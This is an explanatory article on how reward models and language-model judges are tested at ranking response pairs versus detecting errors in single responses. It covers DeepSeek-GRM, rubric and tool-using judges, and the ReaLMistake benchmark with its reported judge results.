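# Detecting errors in single responses with reward models, and why ROC-AUC scores it separately from pairwise preference

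## Reward models, judges and two different tests of them

A reward model scores or ranks responses to a prompt, and developers use it to train another model or to select among its outputs. Reward models became a standard part of building chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers test reward models in two ways. The more common test measures whether the model ranks the better of two answers to the same prompt first. The other, single-response error detection, measures whether the model can identify if a single answer contains a mistake. A model that does well on the first test can still do badly on the second.

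The usual training material is the preference pair: a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. In the standard design, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, the score r, for a prompt and response together. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

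P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 cuts the loss to 0.05, while reversing the original scores raises it to 1.31.

The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of −6 and −7 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, a model could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 5 from every score for another without changing its training loss. How far trained models drift in this way is an empirical question, but a score of 2 has no built-in meaning such as "acceptable". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure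 for this reason. The labels also mix correctness with other things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

An outcome reward model trains on individual responses, each labeled right or wrong, and outputs an estimated probability that a response is correct. It doesn't need a second response for comparison, either in training or in use. Lambert calls these models a relatively niche area, and most preference tuning relies on Bradley–Terry reward models.

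A judge is any model that people use to assess responses. It can be either a reward model or a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions to evaluate, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reprints a widely copied set of instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. They list six factors to consider, which are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and they require a verdict of A, B or C, where C means a tie. A judge that finds both answers wrong can only declare a tie or choose the less bad one, and neither verdict records that both are wrong.

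### One pair, two questions

Suppose a user asks how much 15 notebooks cost at $3.40 each, with 10% off the total. One response correctly gives a total of $51.00, a discount of $5.10 and a final price of $45.90. A second response has the same steps, but an error in the last subtraction makes the final price $46.90.

When a judge compares two answers that differ only in the line giving the total, the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong and which line to check. When the judge sees only the incorrect answer and must decide whether it is acceptable, the method is sound, the layout is tidy and the total is plausible. Nothing points to the slip in the last line, so the judge has to redo the arithmetic to find it.

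A third answer leaves out the discount and gives $51.00. Most people would rank the $46.90 answer above it, since its method is right and its total is closer. A judge that does the same gets the pair right, but the customer still receives a wrong price, and if the pair goes into a preference dataset, the response with the slip is labeled "chosen". A "rejected" response can also contain no mistake, since two correct answers can differ in clarity. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators both rated responses on a five-level scale and compared them. They still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had equal helpfulness ratings.

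Votes from Chatbot Arena give a rough idea of how often both answers are bad in practice. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024, and about 17% were "both are bad". *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent arena that ran for four days at a language-model conference and online, in which 129 of 1,291 valid votes (10%) rejected both answers. These votes reflect dissatisfaction, so they are only a loose guide to errors. A visitor may reject two accurate answers because they are unhelpful, or vote for an answer without noticing its mistake.

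Chen and colleagues also give a small model of such a vote that separates the two questions. The voter perceives qualities q_A and q_B and holds an acceptance level r. If the larger quality falls below r, the voter rejects both answers; otherwise the voter picks the better one. Choosing between A and B depends only on q_A and q_B, while accepting either also depends on r, which is not a property of the pair. In their data, r seems to have changed. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A wrong subtraction is an error whatever the reader expects, but many faults are less clear-cut, and people who label single responses need a stated standard for them.

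Preference datasets tend to discard this information. Wang and colleagues let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so poor that picking a winner would be pointless, and excluded those annotations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements per pair for the larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and removed every pair for which any annotator had chosen that option, leaving 40,476 pairs. This is reasonable for training a model to rank, since such pairs have no reliable winner, but it also removes many of the cases from which a model could have learned that the better of two answers may still be unacceptable.

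### Where ranking is needed and where detection is needed

Best-of-N sampling is the clearest use for ranking. A language model generates N answers to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The scores can all be too high or too low without changing which answer the user sees, as long as their order is right.

Coarse scores, however, make it harder to choose between responses. In an experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that rated responses one at a time produced only about 20 distinct values, and any two responses had a 67% chance of getting the same score. Such a judge might separate terrible answers from decent ones but be of little help in choosing among the decent ones. The researchers then took 3,662 pairs whose scores had tied although the reference preference favoured one answer, and showed the judge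 both answers side by side. It named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the two answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

Ranking fails when every sample is bad, because best-of-N still returns the least bad one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this a false acceptance, and in their experiments the number of false acceptances more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. They consider the risk greatest on hard prompts. To address it, they let annotators reject every response on offer and train the model to score that option at zero. A positive score then means that people would accept the response for that prompt, and the order among responses doesn't change. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, a system set up to withhold answers that missed a calibrated quality threshold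 had 70% fewer false acceptances than ordinary best-of-N. The setting is narrow, but the result shows that a model can learn which responses are acceptable once annotators supply that information.

Developers need to detect errors to filter data as well as to withhold bad answers. They often have a model write its own training examples and use a reward model to decide which to keep. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), includes this as one of the main applications. If the filter only keeps the best example for each prompt, it will keep a faulty one whenever all the examples for that prompt are faulty, so a filter for mistakes has to be able to discard all of them.

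The reward in reinforcement learning can be a score learned from preferences or a right-or-wrong label. Adding the same amount to the preference score of every response to a prompt does no harm, because it does not change which responses training favours. A right-or-wrong label applies to each response separately, so if all the attempts at a problem fail, all of them should receive the low reward. In mathematics and coding, developers can often compute that label by checking the answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes using rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language-model judge applies to a response. The reward then depends on how well the judge can recognise a failure in that response.

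### Counting correct rankings, hits and false alarms

The ranking test is scored by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the judge ranks the better response above the worse one. RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, contains 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so a judge that guesses gets about half of them right. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly compares one correct response with three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25%. This kind of accuracy depends only on the order of responses to the same prompt. The exception is one of RewardBench 2's six parts, which uses questions with several correct answers and where the result also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

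Detecting errors requires a decision about each response. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 10, with higher meaning better, and its operator flags every response that scores at or below a threshold of 4. To see how well the flags work, the operator needs responses that annotators have already sorted into faulty ones, which contain an error, and clean ones, which contain none. The following counts are invented for illustration.

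| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 720 | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Error prevalence is the share of responses that are faulty, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of faulty responses that the judge flags, 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean responses that it flags, 80 of 800, or 10%. Statisticians also call recall the true-positive rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate, with "positive" meaning faulty. Some authors use the opposite convention. In Rho and Lee's paper, "positive" means acceptable, so a false positive is a faulty response that the judge misses, such as any of the 50 misses in the table above.

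Precision, computed from the same counts, is the share of flagged responses that are really faulty. Here it is 150 out of 230, or 65%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 70% here. It is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Moving the threshold changes nearly all of these numbers. If the operator flags every response scoring 6 or below, the judge catches at least as many faulty responses as before but also raises at least as many false alarms. The judge's operating point is its recall and false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold. The right operating point depends on how bad a missed error is compared with an unnecessary check.

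Precision and F1 also depend on how common errors are, even when the judge and its threshold stay the same. If the judge from the table scores 1,000 responses of which only 20 are faulty, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it flags 15 faulty responses and 98 clean ones. Precision drops from 65% to 13%, and F1 from 70% to 23%.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* illustrates the trade-off between these measures, although the task there was to label prompts. It explains why LMArena replaced the language model that marked prompts as testing instruction-following. The old model had a recall of 88.6% but a precision of only 56.6%, so more than four in ten of its marks were wrong. The new one had a precision of 88.6% and a recall of 69.8%. Together with the overall accuracies that LMArena published, these figures imply that about 18% of the test prompts belonged in the category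 and that the false-alarm rate fell from about 15% to 2%. F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The old model was still the better choice for anyone who mainly wanted to miss as few such prompts as possible.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the DeepSeek-GRM reward models in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They reported accuracy at picking the best response on three preference benchmarks, but used ROC-AUC, which measures performance across all possible thresholds, on ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in single responses. They called both metrics standard and did not explain why they used different ones, so the reasons have to be inferred from how the metrics work.

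## How a judge gives a score to a single response

To flag single responses, an operator needs a judge that gives an output for each response, preferably a graded one so that the operator can adjust the threshold. The table shows illustrative outputs from five kinds of judge, each given the same prompt and the notebook answer that ends in $46.90 instead of $45.90.

| Design | Output for the $46.90 answer | Score |
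|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Critique, then a number | A note that 51.00 − 5.10 is 45.90, then −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Generative judge | A written analysis ending in "Score: 4" | 4 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | "Incorrect" | 0 |
| Verdict-token probability | Probability 0.2 for "Yes", 0.6 for "No" | 0.25 |

Bradley–Terry reward models are scalar models whose scores have no fixed zero, so someone has to choose the threshold. In *LIBRA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five scalar reward models on 3,740 answers, half of them wrong, to hard mathematics problems. They chose the threshold that gave each model its highest accuracy, and the best model reached 66.6%. Because they chose the thresholds on the test answers, accuracy on new answers would probably be lower.

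The second design adds a written critique. In CLoud, an example from 2024, a language model first comments on the response, and an output layer then produces a score from the prompt, response and critique. Writing the critique lets the model redo a calculation, but the score may not reflect the critique. When Liu and colleagues built a version of CLoud and averaged eight scores per response, accuracy across four preference benchmarks rose only from 68.5% to 68.8%. They attributed the small gain to scores that barely varied even when the critiques changed a lot.

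A generative judge produces only text, and a program reads the score from an agreed place in it. The scores are usually whole numbers on a short scale, so many responses get the same score. The text varies between runs, so the same response can get different scores, which an operator can combine.

A yes-or-no judge needs no threshold, but it has only one operating point. Zhou and colleagues trained Libra-RM to reason at length and then declare a solution correct or incorrect. Their mathematics version flagged 1,397 of 1,870 wrong answers and 208 of 1,870 correct ones, a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, had a recall of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, and it has no threshold that an operator could adjust to match Libra-RM's recall. Zhou and colleagues broke down the errors of eight judges, and seven of them classified correct answers more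 accurately than wrong ones.

The probability of the verdict word turns a yes-or-no judge into a graded one. Before a language model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, computed the score from the tokens "Yes" and "No":

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

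score = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

With the probabilities in the table, the score is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Scores of 0.45 and 0.02 would both produce the written verdict "No", but an operator can treat them differently.

Xie and colleagues compared this token-probability score with the written verdict and with a probe, a small linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Each method had to decide whether a response met one stated criterion, and GPT-4o supplied the correct labels. On science questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for criteria met and criteria missed) of 0.443 with written verdicts, 0.449 with token probabilities and 0.835 with the probe. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.609, 0.756 and 0.864. The probe had the advantage of training on GPT-4o's labels for 1,000 questions,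 but fine-tuning the larger model on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the macro-F1 of its written verdicts only to 0.642. Models can evidently hold information about a response that doesn't appear in their written verdicts.

### Judges that need two responses

Some judges take two responses together and return only a choice. PairRM, for example, computes one number for the pair, and a positive number selects the first response while a negative number selects the second. A language model instructed to name the best response returns that response's position in the list.

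Neither design gives a useful output for a single response. PairRM's score compares two responses, so it is undefined when there is only one. The language model can only pick the one response it is given, whether that response is flawless or entirely wrong. An operator could supply a stock answer as the second response, but the result would then depend on its quality, and an incorrect response could still beat a poor stock answer.

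Bradley–Terry models also learn from pairs, but they score each response separately, so they do return a number for a lone response.

The input format also limits which training examples a judge can use. Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise judge with the same recipe as DeepSeek-GRM, but its format prevented them from using their single-response examples in reinforcement learning. It averaged 67.8% on the four preference benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B. They suggested that the missing examples might explain the lower score but did not test this separately.

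### How DeepSeek-GRM produces a score

DeepSeek-GRM is a generative judge that accepts one response or several. (GRM stands for generative reward model.) The main version has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma-2. Its instructions list four general criteria, which are instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The model then works in three steps:

1. It writes principles, which are further criteria for this particular prompt, each with a weight. For one programming task it gave 40% to computing the sequence correctly and 20% to handling the first values.
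2. It writes a critique that applies the criteria to each response.
3. It gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10, in a marked place from which a program can extract it.

Without the principles, average accuracy on the preference benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

The instructions also define bands of the scale, and for usefulness they place a response that has factual errors but the right overall direction in the 6 to 8 band. A judge that follows the instructions can therefore give a faulty response a 7, and an operator who flags only scores of 5 or below will miss it.

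Training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each example three times. They discarded judgements whose scores disagreed with the label, dropped examples that the model got right every time, and fine-tuned the new judge on the rest. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the number of responses:

- For one response, the reward is +1 if the score equals the label and −1 otherwise.
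- For several responses, the reward is +1 if the best response scores strictly higher than every other and −1 otherwise.

If the first of two responses is better, scores of 9 and 8 earn +1, as do 2 and 1, but 8 and 8 earn −1. Thus only the rule for one response requires a particular score. The rule for several responses leaves the overall level of the scores open, much as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

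The label was 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Liu and colleagues used such labels only for verifiable questions, whose answers a fixed rule can check, so the judge had no single-response labels for open-ended writing or advice. The instructions for scoring single responses also differed. They required a score of 0 or 1 and listed accuracy and clarity in place of usefulness, detail and relevance.

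For ReaLMistake, the benchmark of single responses, the researchers had the model use the same score range as on the other benchmarks, 1 to 10 by default. They did not explain why. One advantage is that ten levels allow several thresholds, while a score of 0 or 1 allows only one useful threshold. The drawback is that the model had been trained to score single responses only as 0 or 1.

### Voting and the meta reward model

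DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same input several times, writing new principles and a new critique each time, and add up the scores. One run has 10 possible scores, while eight runs have 73 possible totals, from 8 to 80, so fewer responses tie. Two responses that usually receive an 8 might get totals of 61 and 66. A tie leaves a preference pair undecided and counts as only half correct in ROC-AUC.

Having more possible totals helps only if the runs differ in an informative way. Adding eight identical scores of 8 gives 64 but no new information, which is why repeated runs do little for scalar models. For DeepSeek-GRM-27B, average accuracy on the preference benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one sampled run to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32, so most of the gain came from the first eight runs.

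Liu and colleagues give an example with two short programs meant to compute a number sequence. One is correct, and the other is wrong because it adds an extra term to the formula. In each of three runs, the judge saw both programs and scored them as follows.

| Run | Faulty program | Correct program | Meta reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

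The totals put the correct program first, although the critique in the first run wrongly found a mistake in both. The same scores look weaker as a way of detecting errors. The faulty program averaged 6.7 out of 10, and flagging scores of 6 or below would have caught it in only one run.

The last column comes from the meta reward model, a scalar model that estimates how likely the judge's scores are to be right. Its input is the prompt, the responses and one set of principles and critique. Liu and colleagues trained it on judgements they had marked by whether the scores agreed with the labels. By default, the system adds up only the scores from the half of the runs with the highest meta rewards.

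Filtering raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 72.0% with eight runs and from 71.0% to 72.8% with 32. Accuracy improved even though keeping four of eight runs narrows the range of totals to 4–40. The single run with the highest meta reward out of 32 reached 71.5%, compared with 71.0% for the sum of all 32. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from discarding bad critiques rather than from a finer scale. These results are from preference benchmarks; on ReaLMistake, the researchers reported eight-run voting without the filter.

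### What a reference answer changes

Running a judge more times does not give it facts it lacks. In one failure that Liu and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-GRM-27B praised a response for its accurate real-time cryptocurrency prices, although the judge had no way to look them up.

A reference answer removes much of this difficulty, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. Given the correct price of $45.90, a judge of the notebook answer only has to notice that $46.90 is different. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on PPE Correctness, a pairwise test built from tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when the judge also saw the correct answer. The gain varied by type of task:

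| Part of PPE Correctness | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.6% | 99.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 64.8% | 98.2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 97.5% |
| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 50.1% | 86.6% |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 59.8% | 75.9% |

This pattern probably occurs because a science or mathematics question often has one short answer to match, while two correct programs can look quite different and a letter can follow every instruction without resembling the reference letter. The experiment did not test single responses, but a judge can compare a final answer with the reference without seeing a second response, so a similar gain is plausible for single responses.

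Supporting documents are a weaker aid, because a response can agree with a document and still be wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document correctly gives 1949 as the year the book was published, but the response gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it, when the correct year is 1948. The paper's judge first labels each sentence of a response as faithful or unfaithful to the documents, then reasons about what that implies, and finally labels the sentence correct or incorrect.

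On questions from a Chinese search engine, this judge had an F1 of 0.338 at finding incorrect sentences, compared with 0.319 for a model trained only on the correctness labels. Further reinforcement learning raised the judge's F1 to 0.345. The order of steps helped a little, but the judge was far from reliable, even with documents to consult. Errors were rare in this data, which makes a high F1 harder to reach, as with the counts in the previous section.

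### Judges that use tools and rubrics

A judge without a reference answer can still check some things by running code. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained TIR-Judge to write short Python programs, read their output and then score a response or choose between responses. Without this training, access to the tool lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 61.1% to 56.7% when it scored responses one at a time. A TIR-Judge built on the same model reached 70.3% after reinforcement learning.

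TIR-Judge is trained on pairs even in the mode where it scores responses one at a time. The correctness reward in that mode requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one, and no term ties a response's score to whether that response is right. The benchmark accuracies also measure how often the judge orders pairs correctly. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.7% when the judge saw both responses at once, which fits the earlier observation that a second response can show where to look.

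Rubrics break the judgement into smaller questions. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a judge that marks each criterion k as met (a_k = 1) or missed (a_k = 0) and combines the marks using fixed weights w_k:

score = Σ w_k a_k / Σ w_k

If the $46.90 answer failed only "gives the correct final price" out of four equally weighted criteria, it would score 0.75. This average makes a fatal mistake look minor, but the separate marks show which criterion failed.

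Other rubric systems use finer marks or have a tool do part of the scoring. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses "yes", "part" and "no" for each criterion, along with a separate judge that writes a brief explanation and an overall number. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge checks some criteria against a correct answer and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. For others, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the response and passes it to a scoring tool.

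Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, combine rubrics and code in a judge called ReVeR. Earlier systems often derived their criteria by comparing good and bad responses, which can miss a requirement that every response violates. ReVeR writes its rubric from the prompt alone. It separates hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles, which receive 0 to 100 points, and scores each response by itself:

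score = hard rules met + (sum of principle points) / (101 × number of principles)

The second term is always below 1, so no amount of style can make up for a broken hard rule.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for college advice in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. One response contains 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted the p's with a program, scored the responses 3.10 and 2.00, and chose correctly in all six runs. A pairwise judge with the same rule but no tool chose the response with 13 every time, regardless of which response came first.

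ReVeR's total score grows with the number of hard rules in the rubric, so a score of 3.10 means the response follows every hard rule if there are three, but breaks at least one if there are four. To detect errors, an operator would do better to flag any response that breaks a hard rule than to set one threshold for all prompts.

Liu and Wang also found that training for preference accuracy can make a rubric worse at listing requirements. They rewarded the rubric generator when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher, with no reward for ties. Average preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%, and F1 agreement with expert-written rubrics fell from 46.3% to 38.1%. Vaguer qualities such as accuracy replaced many explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Graded principles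 earn more reward in this training because they can separate two responses that break the same hard rule, but a rubric that replaces the rule with these principles no longer shows that both responses broke it.

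## How ReaLMistake was built from naturally occurring mistakes

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on mistakes that language models made on their own, rather than mistakes inserted into good answers. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses from GPT-4-0613 and Llama 2 70B, each labeled by an expert.

Most earlier benchmarks for judges tested how well they rank two responses, and the few with labels on single responses covered a narrow range of tasks. SummEdits has 6,348 examples but only tests whether a judge can tell if a summary agrees with its source. BIG-Bench Mistake has 2,778 examples from logical exercises, such as sorting words, that few people need a chatbot to do.

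### Tasks designed around checkable errors

Kamoi and colleagues wanted errors that were objective, realistic and diverse. By objective they meant that annotators would agree on whether a response contained an error. Summarisation fails this requirement because readers can reasonably disagree about whether a summary captured the important content. The tasks also had to be hard enough for strong models to fail but easy enough for annotators to check. This ruled out grade-school mathematics, which was too easy for the models, as well as specialist questions and very long documents, which were too hard to annotate.

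The researchers therefore began with four criteria that people can apply objectively, and then designed tasks that those criteria would cover:

- **Reasoning correctness:** the steps in the response are logically valid.
- **Instruction-following:** the response meets the requirements stated in the prompt.
- **Context-faithfulness:** the response agrees with the text supplied in the prompt and ignores none of it.
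- **Parameterized knowledge:** the facts that the model supplies from its training are true.

In the first task, math word problem generation, the model must write a problem that meets a list of requirements and then solve it. One prompt required a problem about relative speed on a circular track, with a solution that rounds to the nearest whole number. GPT-4 wrote a problem about how far one runner goes in 2.5 hours and gave the answer as 32 kilometres. The arithmetic is right, but the response counts as faulty because the problem involves neither relative speed nor rounding.

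In fine-grained fact verification, the model receives a sentence from Wikipedia and passages from web articles. It must check every piece of information in the sentence and decide whether the passages support all of it. A sentence with only partial support counts as unsupported.

In answerability classification, the model gets a factual question and an assumed date. It has to answer the question, or call it unanswerable if the question contains a false statement or requires knowledge from after that date. Kamoi and colleagues started from an existing set of questions based on Wikipedia. They had GPT-4 add a detail with a wrong number to a third of them and a detail with some other factual mistake to another third. For the rest, they set the assumed date before a year mentioned in the underlying articles. Although the questions contain deliberate falsehoods, the models made the mistakes in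 the responses on their own.

### One question and two faulty responses

One of these questions asks which era the Norwegian composer honoured by the Grieg crater on Mars worked in. The crater is on Mercury, so a correct response has to say that the question is unanswerable.

GPT-4 identified the composer as Edvard Grieg, gave his birth and death years, and answered "the Romantic era". Everything it wrote about Grieg's life was accurate, but the annotators labeled the response as having a parameterized knowledge error because it accepted the false location of the crater.

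Llama 2 70B did answer that the question was unanswerable, but the reason it gave, that Grieg could not have been alive and composing when astronomers named the crater, was irrelevant. The annotators labeled this response faulty too because of its reasoning, although a check of the final answer alone would have passed it.

ReaLMistake records that both responses contain an error, and why, which a preference label could not do.

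### Annotation and the share of faulty responses

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labeled the responses. They first practiced for about two weeks, with feedback, until they applied the nine pages of instructions consistently. One annotator then labeled each response, and another verified the label. The labeling took about 90 hours, or six minutes a response.

Annotators could also mark a case as "not sure", for instance when a mistake was too minor to settle the label. Kamoi and colleagues removed such cases, along with responses whose errors fell outside the four criteria, such as grammar mistakes. They removed only 3.8% of cases in total, which they took as evidence that people could judge the tasks objectively.

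Experts judged a sample of 35 responses from each combination of task and model to measure how reliably people could detect the errors. Their average F1 was 95.7%. On Llama 2's responses, their F1 was at least 98% on every task, but on GPT-4's it was about 90% on two of the three. On GPT-4's math problems, they found 81.8% of the errors, which corresponds to 18 of 22 faulty responses. The samples are small, but they suggest that even a trained reader misses some of GPT-4's mistakes.

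The table shows error prevalence in the finished benchmark.

| Task | GPT-4-0613 (140 responses per task) | Llama 2 70B (160 responses per task) |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problem generation | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Fine-grained fact verification | 62.9% | 80.6% |
| Answerability classification | 62.1% | 81.2% |

About 650 of the 900 responses contain errors. The researchers chose tasks that would cause errors, so these shares don't measure how often either model made mistakes in ordinary use. The type of error varies with the task. Among GPT-4's responses, 57.1% of the math problems broke an instruction, 45.0% of the fact verifications misread or skipped part of the supplied text, and 40.7% of the answerability responses contained or accepted a false fact.

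### How judges did in 2024

Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 language models as judges in February and March 2024. Each judge saw the prompt and one response, wrote an explanation, and ended with a fixed sentence stating whether the response contained an error. This design gives each judge only one operating point per prompt wording. The researchers reported precision, recall and F1, with accuracy in an appendix, and did not use ROC-AUC.

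The next table gives precision, then recall, for selected judges on GPT-4's responses. The models' figures are averages over four versions of the judging prompt.

| Judge | Math problems | Fact verification | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 94.4% / 48.0% | 100.0% / 6.8% | 79.9% / 11.5% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 88.9% / 59.5% | 95.0% / 11.9% | 88.2% / 12.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.9% / 35.9% | 78.2% / 38.6% | 74.9% / 26.4% |
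| Llama 2 70B | 73.0% / 75.3% | 62.4% / 83.2% | 65.2% / 79.3% |
| Human experts | 100.0% / 81.8% | 95.5% / 95.5% | 95.0% / 86.4% |

On fact verification, GPT-4-0613 was right every time it flagged a response, but it flagged only about 6 of the 88 faulty responses on average. Llama 2 70B flagged most of them, but only 62.4% of its flags were correct, about the same as random flagging would achieve, since 62.9% of the responses were faulty. Its F1 was still more than five times GPT-4-0613's.

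Across the 12 judges, models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings tended to have higher precision and lower recall. On GPT-4's fact verifications, the rank correlation with the rating was 0.78 for precision and −0.77 for recall. On the math problems, however, recall was almost unrelated to the rating. The yes-or-no verdicts do not show whether a stronger judge missed errors because it did not detect them or because it detected something doubtful but had a higher threshold for flagging it.

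The two GPT-4 judges were much better at finding Llama 2's mistakes than GPT-4's. GPT-4-0125's recall was 11.9% on GPT-4's mistakes and 54.8% on Llama 2's in fact verification, and 12.6% and 62.1% in answerability. Llama 2's mistakes don't seem to have been easier to find in general, because Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro all found a smaller share of them than of GPT-4's on these two tasks. A likelier explanation is that the GPT-4 judges had the same weaknesses that led GPT-4 to make its mistakes. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that the Grieg crater is on Mars will make the mistake when answering and miss it when judging. Kamoi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

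### Changing the prompt

The four judging prompts combined two wordings with two orders of the answer options. In one wording, the judge had to "detect errors", and in the other, it had to evaluate whether the response was valid. Both included the same definition of an error, but recall averaged 16.9 percentage points higher with "detect errors".

Switching the order of the options changed average recall by 16.0 points with one wording and 27.2 points with the other. According to the paper's main text, recall was higher with the "error" option first, but a figure caption and the prompts in the appendix imply that it was higher with "no error" first. In both comparisons the effect varied greatly between models, and precision showed no consistent trend. Results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 changed little, so rewording the prompt did not fix the low recall of the strongest judges.

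More detailed instructions did not reliably help either. Kamoi and colleagues added steps telling the judge to read the prompt and response carefully and comment on each requirement. This raised Claude 3 Opus's recall by 19.5 points on GPT-4's math problems but lowered it by 31.8 points on fact verification.

Newer models are still sensitive to the wording of the prompt, especially when it changes what the judge looks for. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in written reasoning about moral scenarios that combined an image and a text, then tested six judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The detection rate for omissions, where the reasoning skipped a necessary step, was 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with one based on a list of error types. The false-alarm rate was 20% with both, so the second prompt made the judge better at telling faulty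 reasoning from clean. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%. The prompt made little difference to the detection of contradictions and invented details.

A prompt can also change the definition of an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare an answer with a short reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the answer correctly adds that Paris lies on the Seine. A judge that requires the reference to support every claim will flag the answer, but a judge checking for false statements should not. The researchers had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For most combinations of judge and answering model, switching from the first criterion to the second brought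 the verdicts closer to the human labels and left the judge's mistakes less skewed towards false alarms.

### Combining several verdicts

Kamoi and colleagues also tried self-consistency, in which a judge produces several outputs and the most common verdict is used. They generated five outputs for each of 50 GPT-4 responses per task. GPT-4-0125's recall rose from 65.5% to 75.9% on the math problems and from 12.9% to 16.1% on fact verification, but fell from 14.3% to 10.7% on answerability. The other two judges did not improve consistently either.

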